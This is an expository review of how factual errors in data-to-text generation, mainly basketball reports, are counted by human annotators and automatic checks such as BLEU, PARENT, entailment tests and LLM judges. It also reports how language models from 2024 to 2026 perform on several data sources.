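Thomson and colleagues then had annotators check 40 human-written stories from RotoWire, the dataset that supplied the training texts for all three generators. They expected very few errors and worried that the annotators would stop paying attention, so they planted 355 false statements, about nine per story. They swapped players for teammates, changed numbers by up to 30%, and replaced words with their opposites, such as "win" with "loss". At least two annotators found 94% of the planted errors.

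The annotators also found 63 errors that the sportswriters made, an average of 1.58 per story. If such errors occur independently, the true average is probably between 1.2 and 2, given the sample size.

Of the 63 errors, 37 were wrong numbers. One writer gave a player 43 minutes on court instead of 34, and others seem to have copied a figure from the next row or column of the table. Some of the remaining errors were closer to differences of opinion. The annotators objected when a writer called the Indiana Pacers "desperate", because the team had won half its games and had 19 left to play.

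The total of 63 leaves out statements that the annotators could not check, which averaged 3.25 per story in the human-written stories and about one per story in the neural ones. Thomson and colleagues set the human stories' uncheckable statements aside because sportswriters know more than the box score contains, whereas the generators' uncheckable statements were nearly always false. That decision is reasonable, but it greatly affects the comparison. The neural stories have about 12 times as many errors as the human ones if we exclude uncheckable statements from both, and about four times as many if we include them.

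In *Humans make mistakes too*, Reiter writes that human-written stories contained many more errors than the team had expected, which led him to withdraw an earlier claim about how few errors a story must have to be publishable. The finding comes from a single dataset, so it may not hold for other newsrooms.

People also make kinds of errors that are rare in generated text. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei printed between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 121 concerned a wrong word or name, 79 a wrong number and 30 a whole phrase. Many were typing or reading slips, such as "two tons" for 20,000 tons, "per barrel" for "per gallon", or a surname typed with the wrong characters that are pronounced the same way. Only one of 620 false answers in two collections of language-model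 errors was a slip of these kinds. The models usually gave a different name of the same type or a different number with the same number of digits, which may be harder for an editor to spot. The corrections include only errors that somebody noticed, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

### Two language models and three input formats

Sundararajan and colleagues adapted the protocol in 2025 to test whether input format affects the number of errors. They chose 30 professional games from December 2024 and January 2025, with a mix of close and one-sided results. The models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, came out before that season began, so their training data could not have included reports of the games.

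The input was a play-by-play log, which lists more than 450 events per game. Each model received each game in three formats and had to write a 450-word summary of each, based strictly on the data, for a total of 180 summaries. The table gives the average number of errors per 100 words, with 95% confidence intervals. Tokens are the words and word pieces that a model reads.

| Input format | How one shot appears | Tokens per game | Llama | Qwen |
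|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original log | a phrase: "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft" | 13,000 | 7.05 (6.51–7.59) | 6.04 (5.71–6.37) |
| Table | one row, with columns for player, action, outcome, distance and score | 28,000 | 3.20 (2.84–3.57) | 2.92 (2.71–3.14) |
| JSON | nested fields, each with its own label | 70,000–80,000 | 2.17 (1.93–2.41) | 2.14 (1.85–2.42) |

Switching from the original log to JSON, a standard format for labelled data, cut errors by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen. The differences between formats were statistically significant for both models. The two models differed reliably only on the original log. The longest input produced the fewest errors, so a long input does not by itself make a model less accurate.

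Some of the improvement may come from the players' full names rather than from the layout and its labels. The original log shortens first names to initials, while the other formats give them in full. When Qwen worked from the log, it credited plays to Frank Ntilikina and Christian Wood, neither of whom was in the league that season. The correct players were Fred VanVleet and Cam Whitmore, whose first names start with the same letters.

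Even with JSON input, a summary contained about ten errors. None of the 180 summaries was free of errors, and the most accurate had just over one per 100 words. Many of the errors involved getting a player's action wrong, such as calling a jump shot a layup, or saying that a team had "tied the game" when it hadn't. Both models' errors sometimes favoured star players. One summary credited LeBron James with baskets scored by his teammate Dalton Knecht, as we would expect if associations from pretraining sometimes override the data.

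Llama made almost twice as many number errors per 100 words as Qwen (1.82 against 0.93, averaged over the formats). But it also used more numbers, 8 to 12 for each quarter of a game against Qwen's 5 or 6. On those rough figures, each model got about one number in five wrong, so Llama's higher error rate seems to come mainly from using more numbers.

The marking was less rigorous than in 2020. One author marked all 180 summaries, at 30 to 60 minutes each, and a second annotator marked nine of them. In those nine, the two annotators found 151 of the same errors, one found 27 more, and the other found 10 more. They agreed on 96% of number errors but only 31% of subjective wording, such as "pivotal moment". Sundararajan and colleagues say that subjective wording is not a factual error, yet they include roughly 390 cases of it in their total of 3,312 errors. The total could therefore be too high,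 or it could be too low because a single annotator misses some errors.

### The three studies on one scale

| Source of the stories | Errors per 100 words |
|---|---|
| Neural generators, 2017–2020 | 6.9 |
| Language models from 2024, original log | 6.0–7.1 |
| Language models from 2024, table | 2.9–3.2 |
| Language models from 2024, JSON | 2.1–2.2 |
| Human sportswriters | about 0.5 |

On this scale, the language models with JSON made less than a third as many errors as the older generators and about four times as many as the sportswriters. These ratios are only a rough guide because the tasks differed. The older generators worked mainly from box scores, which already contain each player's total, while the language models had to follow hundreds of events and work out which ones mattered. The language models might have made fewer errors with box scores.

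The rules for counting also differed. The figure for human stories excludes uncheckable statements, while the others include them. Three annotators voted on each error in the neural and human stories, but one person judged the errors in the language models' output. Errors per 100 words also depend on how many facts the writer includes, as the comparison of Llama and Qwen shows. Counting correct facts as well as wrong ones would solve that problem, but none of the three studies does so.

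The gap in error counts between the older generators and the sportswriters is large enough to remain despite these caveats. The gap between the language models and the sportswriters probably is too, although its size is uncertain.

### What an error count leaves out

The annotators mark only errors in what a story says, so a story that never mentions the result could get a perfect score. Omissions can be more common than false statements. In an experiment that Reiter describes, doctors corrected other doctors' summaries of consultations with an actor. They identified 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions per summary, though they marked some of the statements as incorrect by mistake.

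Every error also counts the same, so a wrong winner and a rebound total that is off by one each add one to the score. Thomson and colleagues point out that even equally small errors can differ in importance. If a player had nine rebounds, writing "ten" may be worse than writing "eight", because ten can turn a performance into a double-double. They suggest that annotators could record how serious each error is, or whether it reduces their trust in the system, but their own counts include neither.

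Counting errors also doesn't show why they happened. A generator that writes "one goal" for a player who scored three may have misread the data, or the data may have been wrong. In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues therefore recommend describing errors in the text without guessing at their cause. Experiments that change one thing at a time can reveal more about causes, and Sundararajan and colleagues tried to do this with the input format.

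Findings from basketball reports also may not hold for other subjects. Thomson and colleagues tried the error categories on a German basketball report, a baseball report and two texts generated from Wikipedia tables. The categories worked with small changes, such as a separate label for dates, but four texts are too few to establish error rates.

### Are there expert counts for 2026 models?

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for the leading models of 2026. They very probably make fewer errors than the two models from 2024, but it is unclear how many fewer.

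Detailed error counts have long been rare. Van Miltenburg and colleagues found that only four of the 35 papers at a 2020 text generation conference that could have included an error analysis did so. Two papers from 2026 come closest to providing such counts. For *Tree-of-Text* (Chiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators checked reports on ten matches from each of three datasets, covering badminton, basketball and baseball. But the reports were written by GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, and the annotators had to be fluent in English, not experts in the sport. They counted statements that the tables supported and statements that the tables contradicted. An invented winning streak would be neither, so the count could miss much of what the 2020 protocol catches.

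In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) asked three people to mark errors in 240 texts from five domains, including ice hockey. The annotators agreed well on incorrect facts (0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on uncheckable or misleading statements. The texts came from three small models and one larger open model, none of them a leading model. Song and colleagues chose the inputs partly by the errors that another language model, GPT-5.1, had already flagged. This helps to compare human and automatic marking, but the human counts therefore don't measure how often errors occur in ordinary output.

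## Automatic checks and how many errors they catch

Having people check every story a system writes would be slow and expensive, and automatic checks are much cheaper. Researchers test these checks against errors that people have marked. A check's recall is the share of those errors that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. On basketball stories, a widely used check had a recall below 40% even for the two kinds of error it could detect. The best automatic check in a 2021 competition had a recall of 69% and a precision of about 75%. Newer checks based on language models do well on short texts but are still weak on facts that aren't in the source data.

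### Word overlap and the wrong number

BLEU calculates what share of a text's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four words also occur in the reference, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. (It also penalises texts that are shorter than the reference.) Suppose the reference is "Ruiz led the Herons with 31 points" and a generator writes "Ruiz led the Herons with 22 points". Then

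$\text{BLEU} = \left(\tfrac{6}{7} \cdot \tfrac{4}{6} \cdot \tfrac{3}{5} \cdot \tfrac{2}{4}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.64$

If the generator writes "Ruiz paced the Herons with 31 points", which is true and means the same thing, the four shares don't change and the score is still 0.64. "Ruiz scored 31 for the Herons" is also true, but it scores 0 because it shares no run of three words with the reference. In a 300-word story, one wrong number affects at most ten of about 1,200 word sequences, so it barely changes the score.

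Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) introduced the RotoWire dataset in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* and found BLEU unsatisfactory for texts as long as RotoWire's, because it mainly rewards fluency. Thomson and colleagues say they have seen no evidence that BLEU or any other score based on reference texts predicts factual accuracy. They add that the story of a game can be told correctly in many ways, and a few references cannot cover them all.

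### PARENT: comparing with the table as well

References cause a second problem when they contain facts that are missing from the data. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) introduces the PARENT score for this case. PARENT credits a text for agreeing with either the reference or the table, and does not penalise it for leaving out what only the reference contains.

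PARENT needs an estimate of whether the table supports a word sequence $g$. In the simplest version, this estimate $w(g)$ is the share of the words in $g$ that occur anywhere in the table, including its headings. Let $G$ be the generated text, $R$ the reference and $T$ the table. $\#_G(g)$ and $\#_R(g)$ count how often $g$ occurs in each text, and $\#_{G,R}(g)$ is the smaller of the two counts. The precision for sequences of length $n$ is

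$E_p^n = \dfrac{\sum_{g \in G} \left[\#_{G,R}(g) + \big(\#_G(g) - \#_{G,R}(g)\big)\,w(g)\right]}{\sum_{g \in G} \#_G(g)}$

A sequence that matches the reference earns 1, and any other sequence earns $w(g)$. (Precision and recall here describe the text, not how well the check finds errors.) PARENT calculates recall against the reference and the table separately:

$E_r^n(R) = \dfrac{\sum_{g \in R} \#_{G,R}(g)\,w(g)}{\sum_{g \in R} \#_R(g)\,w(g)} \qquad E_r(T) = \dfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \dfrac{\mathrm{LCS}(r_k, G)}{|r_k|}$

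The weights $w(g)$ in the first formula remove reference content that the table doesn't support. In the second, $r_k$ is the value of the $k$-th of $K$ table entries, $|r_k|$ is its length in words, and LCS is the number of those words that appear in the text in the same order. The overall recall is $E_r(R)^{1-\lambda} E_r(T)^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much coverage of the table matters. PARENT averages over sequences of one to four words and combines precision and recall into an F-score, their harmonic mean.

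For a short example, take a table with three entries (player: Ruiz, team: Herons, points: 31) and the reference "Ruiz scored 31 points on Friday". The day is not in the table. With single words only and $\lambda = 0.5$, two candidate sentences score as follows:

| | "Ruiz scored 31 points on Monday" | "Herons player Ruiz scored 31 points" |
|---|---|---|
| Words shared with the reference | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
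| PARENT precision | 5/6 | 6/6 |
| Recall against the reference | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| Recall against the table | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| PARENT | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Plain word matching gives the sentence with the invented day a higher score than the other one, while PARENT ranks it lower. Dhingra and colleagues give a similar case from WikiBio. The reference says that Michael Dahlquist drummed for the Seattle band Silkworm, which his table does not mention. A candidate sentence that puts him in the Grateful Dead gets a BLEU score of 0.79, while one that says only that he was a drummer gets 0.71. PARENT reverses the order, scoring them 0.76 and 0.82 respectively.

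However, $w(g)$ doesn't depend on where in the table a word occurs. If we add a row for Abbot of the Foxes, with 22 points, then every word in "Herons player Ruiz scored 22 points" occurs in the table or the reference, so this false sentence still has perfect single-word precision. It also covers as many table entries as the true sentence does. It scores lower only because the reference contains "31". If the reference left out Ruiz's total, the true and false sentences would get the same score. This matters less in WikiBio, where each table describes one person, than in box scores.

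To validate PARENT, Dhingra and colleagues had crowd workers compare sentences from 16 models on 1,100 WikiBio examples, and told them to count unsupported information against a sentence even if it was true. PARENT's scores for the models agreed with the workers' preferences better than BLEU's did. The workers also rated the best network's sentences above the human-written references, probably because so many of the references contain additional facts. The experiment tested PARENT's ability to rank models, but not its ability to find particular errors.

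### Slot error rate and a weather detector

If a text is supposed to express a few known attributes, a program can look for each one. In an E2E restaurant record, each attribute is a slot, and the slot error rate is

$\text{SER} = \dfrac{\text{missing} + \text{wrong} + \text{added}}{\text{slots in the input}}$

If the record has four slots and the text omits the price and gives the wrong area, the slot error rate is 50%. The program usually finds slots by searching for patterns hand-written for that dataset, such as "riverside" and "by the river" for one value of the area.

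*Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) compared the E2E pattern script with expert annotation. On descriptions from one neural generator, the script agreed with the experts on whether the text was correct 99.5% of the time. On human-written descriptions, agreement fell to 88.5%, and more than a fifth of the script's flags were false alarms. Agreement for a second script, written by another team for the same dataset, fell from 100% to 76.5%. People phrase things in ways that the patterns do not cover. The E2E script also ignores some additions that do not belong to any slot, such as "with full service".

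González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with hallucination and omission in neural Natural Language Generation*, built a similar detector for weather texts. They trained their generator, which writes in Spanish, on descriptions by meteorologists at MeteoGalicia, the official weather agency of Galicia in north-western Spain. Its input is a table that gives one of 20 sky conditions for each of 32 zones in the morning, afternoon and night, 96 values in all. The detector searches the text for the exact names of these conditions. It reports a hallucination if the text mentions a condition that is not in the table or puts one in the wrong zone, and an omission if it leaves out a condition that is in the table.

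In 272 texts, the detector reported 46 hallucinations, and a meteorologist considered 12 of them admissible. One text mentioned hail when the table listed only showers and sunny intervals, which the meteorologist accepted because widespread rain often brings hail somewhere. All 12 are still hallucinations if texts are judged only against the data, so the disagreement comes more from the meteorologist using a different standard than from detector errors.

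The detector's reports of omissions were less useful. It reported omissions in 160 texts, but the meteorologist found many of those in a sample acceptable, and sometimes preferable to a long list of conditions. It also reported an omission when a text expressed "high clouds" as "open skies will prevail", which the meteorologist considered correct. González-Corbelle and colleagues did not measure recall. Since the detector does not recognize synonyms, it would miss an invented condition if the text used another name for it.

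### Relation generation: extracting facts and looking them up

A box score has far too many values for handwritten patterns. Wiseman and colleagues therefore trained a model to extract facts from the text, on the theory that extracting facts is much easier than writing a good report. Their check, called relation generation, has three steps:

1. In each sentence, pair every player, team or city with every number.
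2. For each pair, predict what the number measures, such as points or rebounds, or that the two are unrelated.
3. Look up each resulting fact in the records.

The model should extract "Ruiz, points, 22" from "Ruiz led the Herons with 22 points", a fact that the table contradicts. The score is the share of extracted facts that the records contain. The model was trained on the RotoWire stories, which a program labeled by matching names and numbers in the text to the records. On held-out stories, the model was over 90% accurate and recovered about 60% of the facts that the records support.

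Thomson and Reiter tested relation generation on the 21 stories from their first round of annotation. They used an extended version that also covers weekdays and next opponents.

| Error type | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 34% | 57% |
| Name | 39% | 76% |
| Word, context, not checkable, other | cannot detect | – |

Those percentages correspond to about 104 of the 418 errors in the stories, or a quarter. The count is generous because, when a wrong name made several numbers look wrong, flags on those numbers counted as a match.

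Yet generators had scored above 90% on this measure. Thomson and colleagues find it worrying that the two newer generators in their study scored above 87% while making at least 16 errors per story. A high score is compatible with many errors because it covers only the statements that the model extracts. If 27 of a story's 30 extracted facts are correct, the story scores 90%, regardless of how many other false statements it makes.

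The statements it misses are often the ones that generators get wrong. One story describes the Raptors "out-scoring the Heat 64-52 in the first half alone", but the records give points only by quarter and for the whole game. Another says a player scored 37 points over two games when he scored 33, but the records don't include the earlier game. They also have no entry for a "double-double". Thomson and colleagues add that the extraction model is trained only on facts that are in the data, with no examples of hallucination, so it learns to recognise true statements rather than false ones.

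### Entailment in both directions

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Dušek and Kasner used a network already trained for this task to compare data with generated text. A template first turns each fact in the data into a sentence. If the text does not entail one of these sentences, it has omitted that fact. If all the sentences together do not entail the text, it contains a hallucination.

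In their example, the input contains two facts, that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is in the riverside area. The generated text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area."

| Premise | Hypothesis | Probability of entailment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| the text | "Blue Spice is a pub." | 0.04 | omission |
| the text | "Blue Spice is located in the riverside." | 0.97 | fine |
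| both facts | the text | 0.11 | hallucination |

On E2E, this check agreed with the pattern script 93% of the time about whether a text was correct, although it had no training on restaurant descriptions. Against the expert annotations, its accuracy was 97.8% on the neural generator's texts, with 95% recall and 84% precision. Its accuracy on human-written texts was only 70%.

On WebNLG, which covers many more subjects, the entailment check agreed with crowd workers' ratings in just over 75% of cases. Its confidence had a correlation of 0.63 with those ratings, compared with the 0.59 reported for BLEU and 0.73 for METEOR, another word-matching score. Word matching therefore works better on short texts than on long stories. Unlike BLEU and METEOR, the entailment check needs no reference text.

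Dušek and Kasner read 100 disagreements from each dataset and found that the check had been right in 42 of one set and 45 of the other. In other cases it wrongly rejected "cheap" for a price under £20, or "adult-only" for a restaurant that is not family-friendly. Some mistakes came from automatically extracted templates, which sometimes produced odd sentences, such as one saying that a person "was United States". When Dušek and Kasner replaced the handwritten E2E templates with one all-purpose template, the check's precision on the generator's texts fell from 84% to 36%.

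The check for hallucinations gives one result for the whole text, so it doesn't show which words are wrong. The method would also be hard to apply to a game report. The omission test makes sense only if the text should express every fact, and the network (RoBERTa) accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, too few for a box score written out as sentences.

### The 2021 competition

Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, report the results of a shared task, a competition in which research teams tackle the same problem. The teams had to mark the wrong words in neural basketball stories and name the type of error. They received 60 annotated stories for development, and the organisers tested their checks on 30 new ones containing 622 errors. Four teams took part:

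| Team | Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laval University, with a human | software highlights suspicious words, then one person marks the errors | 84% | 88% |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | compares each sentence with true sentences about the game | 69% | 76% |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | separate rules and classifiers for different types of error | 52% | 49% |
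| Laval University, software only | table look-up and classifiers | 50% | 33% |
| Eurecom | turns claims into database queries, mainly for numbers | 8% | 31% |

Because the box score is large, the best automatic check uses only the parts most relevant to each sentence. A rule-based program first writes many simple, true sentences about the game. The check then picks the ones most similar to the sentence being tested, and a language model compares that sentence with them and marks its errors. The team trained this model on the annotated stories and on artificial errors.

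The 30 stories contained 622 errors, and this check had a recall of 69%, so it missed about six errors per story. It also raised between four and five false alarms per story. Its recall was 78% for numbers, 75% for names and 51% for words. It found no context errors because it processes one sentence at a time and cannot detect that "Abbot added 22" follows a sentence about the other team.

A person working with the software found 75% of the context errors, though most of the flags in that category were wrong. Together they found about the same share of all errors as one annotator working without software, who raised fewer false alarms. The main benefit of the highlighting therefore seems to be speed.

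Every automatic check missed the same 84 errors. Thomson and Reiter sorted them by the kind of sentence they were in:

| Kind of sentence | Errors missed by all |
|---|---|
| Simple facts, such as one player's statistics under another's name | 27 |
| Comparisons between teams, such as "out-scoring the Kings 28-28" | 26 |
| "The only other" player to reach some total | 14 |
| Facts from other games | 11 |
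| Groups of players, such as a duo | 6 |

To check a claim about "the only other Net to reach double figures", a program has to find every Nets player with ten or more points and make sure the story has already mentioned all but one. Thomson and Reiter warn that errors in such claims may become a larger share of the total as generators stop making simple errors. A check's recall therefore depends on which generator it is checking. If a newer generator made only word errors, and the best automatic check did as well on them as it did in 2021, it would find about half.

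### Language models as judges

A large language model can also check the text. Developers give this "LLM judge" the data and the text and ask for a score, or for a list of errors that gives the wrong words and type of error in each case. A list is more useful because people can check it. Judges can also explain errors in their own words. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025), the strongest models' explanations matched a person's in about two-thirds of cases, but none of the 12 datasets was for a data-to-text task.

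Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, trained smaller models specifically to compare data with text. XQDT labels each fact in the input as correct, incorrect or omitted, and lists any extra facts in the text. The scores follow from the counts:

$P = \dfrac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{extra} + \text{incorrect}} \qquad R = \dfrac{\text{correct}}{\text{correct} + \text{omitted} + \text{incorrect}}$

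The XQDT example has five facts about Marie Curie in its data. The text gets three of them right, gives her birthplace as Krakow instead of Warsaw, and omits the year of her death. It also mentions her move to Paris and her husband Pierre, which are not in the data. Three of the text's six claims match the data, so $P = 3/6 = 0.5$ and $R = 3/5 = 0.6$. Both additions are true, but they lower $P$ because XQDT measures agreement with the data.

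Efimov-Zhang and colleagues created training examples by altering matching pairs of data and text from WebNLG and E2E. For example, deleting a fact from the data leaves the text with extra information. They checked a sample of 180 altered pairs and found the intended error in 169. The table below compares their largest Qwen3 model with GPT-5.1, which received only instructions, on artificial errors in WebNLG. The scores combine precision and recall for each kind of error.

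| Label | GPT-5.1 with a prompt | Trained 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | 82% | 97% |
| Incorrect | 78% | 97% |
| Extra | 18% | 81% |

This comparison favours the trained model, which was trained on errors constructed in the same way as the test errors. The gap for extra facts probably also reflects the scoring. An extra fact counts as found only if the model writes its subject, relation and object exactly as the dataset does, and GPT-5.1 had no training on the dataset's vocabulary. But extra facts were also the hardest category for the trained models. A model can copy an omitted fact from the input, but it has to find an extra fact in the text and put it into the right form.

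The trained models' advantage shrank on errors that nobody had planted. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues asked people to verify the errors reported in KELM, which pairs Wikidata facts with machine-written sentences. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had 69% precision and 74% recall, while GPT-5.1 had 64% precision and 87% recall. Their combined scores were 68.9% and 68.1%, a difference well within the margin of error.

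Results for added facts were much worse on E2E texts that people had labelled. The same 8-billion-parameter model found 23% of the texts that people had marked as containing additions, and people had marked only 24% of the texts it flagged. But the people hardly agreed with one another about additions (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10), so the poor results may be due to unreliable labels as much as to the model.

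Performance on artificial errors poorly predicted agreement with human ratings. The 14-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 8-billion one on artificial errors, but its scores correlated less well with human ratings of WebNLG texts (0.70, against 0.90 for the smaller model). In a 2026 experiment, the choice of judge changed the size of a measured effect three- to fourfold.

### Can models catch errors in their own news reports?

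All the checks so far compared the text with data. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) tested how well models could check claims without any. GPT-4o and GLM-4, two models from 2024, wrote 92 news stories from short prompts rather than from records. Each prompt contained something false. One asked for a report on the 2024 Australian Open women's final but gave the wrong date, and another asked for a story about the late Kobe Bryant rejoining the Lakers. The researchers extracted 1,337 claims from the stories by hand and asked the models whether each was true.

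GPT-4o gave these verdicts on 697 claims from its own stories, first from memory and then with results from a Google search:

| | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 71% |
| Wrong | 5% | 13% |
| No verdict | 45% | 16% |

The main effect of search was that GPT-4o gave verdicts on claims it had otherwise left without one, and some of those verdicts were wrong. It labelled 68 of the 532 false claims true, up from 29 without search, and 24 of the 165 true claims false, up from 4. When a search returned nothing, GPT-4o still gave a verdict about two-thirds of the time. Yao and colleagues suggest that it may have treated an empty list of results as a sign that the claim was false. That would usually be correct here, because 76% of the claims were false. Labelling every claim false would have beaten the 71% that GPT-4o achieved with search, but it would be useless for real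 news.

Local stories were much harder than national ones. From memory, GPT-4o gave no verdict, a wrong verdict or wrong reasons for 80% of the claims in local stories and 39% in national stories. This matters for automated news, much of which covers minor events that few other sources report. With a box score, a model can check Ruiz's points without searching or relying on memory. But if the story also names the Herons' next opponent and the data contains no schedule, the model has no data to check that claim against, like GPT-4o in this study.

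### Why a check that ranks systems well can still let errors through

Researchers often validate a check by testing whether it ranks systems in the same order as people do. Ranking systems is easier than judging single texts, because errors in the check's scores partly cancel out over many texts. On texts from the 2020 WebNLG competition, the combined score from one version of XQDT correlated with people's scores at 0.91 for whole systems, but only 0.64 for single texts. Every other check that Efimov-Zhang and colleagues tested on these texts also did worse on single texts.

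Suppose a check flags 70% of faulty stories and 10% of sound ones. System A writes 1,000 stories, 200 of them faulty, and system B writes 1,000 with 100 faulty. The check flags about 220 of A's stories and 160 of B's, so it correctly ranks B first. But if an editor publishes only the stories from B that pass, about 30 faulty ones will still appear, and about 90 of the 160 flagged stories will be sound ones held back by mistake.

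A very inaccurate check can still rank systems well. Dhingra and colleagues adapted the relation generation metric to WikiBio, using a model that extracted facts from biographies. The model's F-score for recovering the table was only 35%, yet scores based on it agreed with people's ranking of systems about as well as PARENT did.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the best system is good enough. The neural basketball generators differed in how many errors they made, but none produced text that was close to publishable. Thomson and colleagues note that users probably care more about whether a system works than about its rank.

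Before releasing a story, an editor needs to know that the check has found every serious error in it. A check that finds each error independently with a probability of 69% will find both errors in a two-error story only 48% of the time. In a story with ten errors, roughly the number the 2024 language models made with JSON input, it will find them all about 2% of the time.

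## Tests of large language models on different kinds of data

Language models misstate some kinds of data much more often than others. In tests published in 2026, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, never contradicted a short list of facts in 100 texts, though it sometimes added details. When it wrote weather forecasts from long tables of readings, about half had at least one error.

### Fresh data and errors in four texts out of five

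Standard datasets such as WebNLG have been on the web for years, so a language model may have seen the test records and their human-written texts in pretraining. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, avoided this problem with Quintd, a tool that collects new records from public web services. Their collection, QUINTD-1, has 100 test records from each of five sources: Wikidata facts, ice hockey results, weather readings, phone specifications and health statistics. Models must turn these into descriptions, match reports, forecasts, product texts and chart captions, respectively.

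Kasner and Dušek gave the records to three open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, each with about seven billion parameters. The texts were fluent, but more than 80% of them had at least one error, whether people or GPT-4 marked the errors. Song and colleagues, who later used the same data, give a range of 76% to 86%.

Larger models usually did better at the time, but size was not the only factor. For *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models*, Mahapatra and Garain (2024) trained 12 models with 0.14 to 13 billion parameters on five datasets and scored the output with automatic checks. On one of those checks, the OPT models with 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters both scored 0.36 on restaurant descriptions, while Llama 2 scored 0.46 with seven billion.

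### What GPT-4.1 gets wrong

Song and colleagues repeated the QUINTD-1 test with newer models. Their main judge, GPT-5.1, marked and classified the errors in each text but ignored omissions and reasonable rounding. The table shows GPT-4.1's average number of errors per text.

| Data | Input length (tokens) | Contradicts the data | Not in the data | Misleading | All errors | Texts with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
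| Wikidata facts | 122 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 11% |
| Ice hockey | 335 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 26% |
| Phones | 1,280 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.00 | 1.05 | 57% |
| Weather | 3,294 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 49% |
| Health statistics | 3,742 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 38% |

On average, 36% of the texts had an error, less than half the rate of the 2024 models. The comparison is rough because the judges were different.

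GPT-4.1 contradicted the data twice in 300 texts about Wikidata facts, hockey and phones, and 55 times in 200 texts about weather and health statistics. The model can copy values from a phone's specification, but to write a forecast or a chart caption it often has to find a maximum, identify a trend or match a reading to the right day.

Text length doesn't explain the pattern, although longer texts have more room for errors. Song and colleagues also report text lengths for Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It contradicted the data 1.34 times per 100 tokens of output on weather and 0.95 times on health statistics, but at most 0.11 times on the other three sources. The order was nearly reversed for unsupported additions, with 1.12 per 100 tokens on Wikidata facts and 0.07 on health statistics.

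### Training a small model on a large model's texts

Because QUINTD-1 has no reference texts, Song and colleagues used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from texts that a large "teacher" model writes:

1. Train Qwen3-32B, the teacher, on about 40,000 WebNLG pairs of facts and human-written text.
2. Take 100 further records from each source and make many more from them, by keeping only part of a record or by altering its values. A hockey record has eight blocks of data, for example, so it yields $2^8 - 1 = 255$ versions, including the full one.
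3. Have the teacher write a text for every record.
4. Train a student with 1.7 billion parameters on the resulting pairs, using the ordinary training loss.

For phones, the teacher was the original Qwen3-32B because it made fewer errors there than the version trained on WebNLG. The next table gives errors per text, again judged by GPT-5.1.

| Model | Wikidata | Hockey | Phones | Weather | Health |
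|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompt only | 0.12 | 0.37 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 2.53 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on WebNLG | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompt only | 0.74 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 6.10 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on WebNLG | 0.37 | 1.49 | 2.16 | 16.66 | 2.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, distilled | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 2.01 | 0.36 |

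The distilled student made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 on four of the five sources, although on Wikidata the difference is only two errors in 100 texts. On the fifth, weather, it made more than twice as many. Song and colleagues chose the best version of the student for each source partly by its results on these same test records, which makes its results look slightly better than they should.

Training on WebNLG helped the 32-billion-parameter model mainly by reducing unsupported statements. Averaged over the five sources, these fell from 0.35 to 0.08 per text, while contradictions fell only from 0.50 to 0.41. This is probably because the training loss pushes the model to imitate WebNLG's human-written texts, which add little to their facts, but WebNLG's short lists of facts give it no practice in summarising 3,000 tokens of temperatures. The small model did much worse on weather after the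 same training. Its forecasts grew from 126 to 767 tokens on average, and its errors nearly tripled.

### How reliable the error counts are

Song and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a second judge. The two judges' average scores for systems had a correlation of 0.96, so the judges ranked the systems similarly. The correlation was 0.67 for individual texts and only 0.26 for unsupported statements in individual texts.

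Error rates also differ between the judges. For Qwen3-32B trained on WebNLG, GPT-5.1 found errors in 8% of the Wikidata texts and Gemini in 27%. On phones, GPT-5.1 counted more unsupported statements than Gemini did, with 0.42 per text against 0.03 for the untrained Qwen3-32B. Almost all of GPT-4.1's errors on phones were also unsupported statements. The published Gemini results do not include GPT-4.1, so its rate of 1.05 errors per phone text comes from GPT-5.1 alone and might be far lower with Gemini as the judge.

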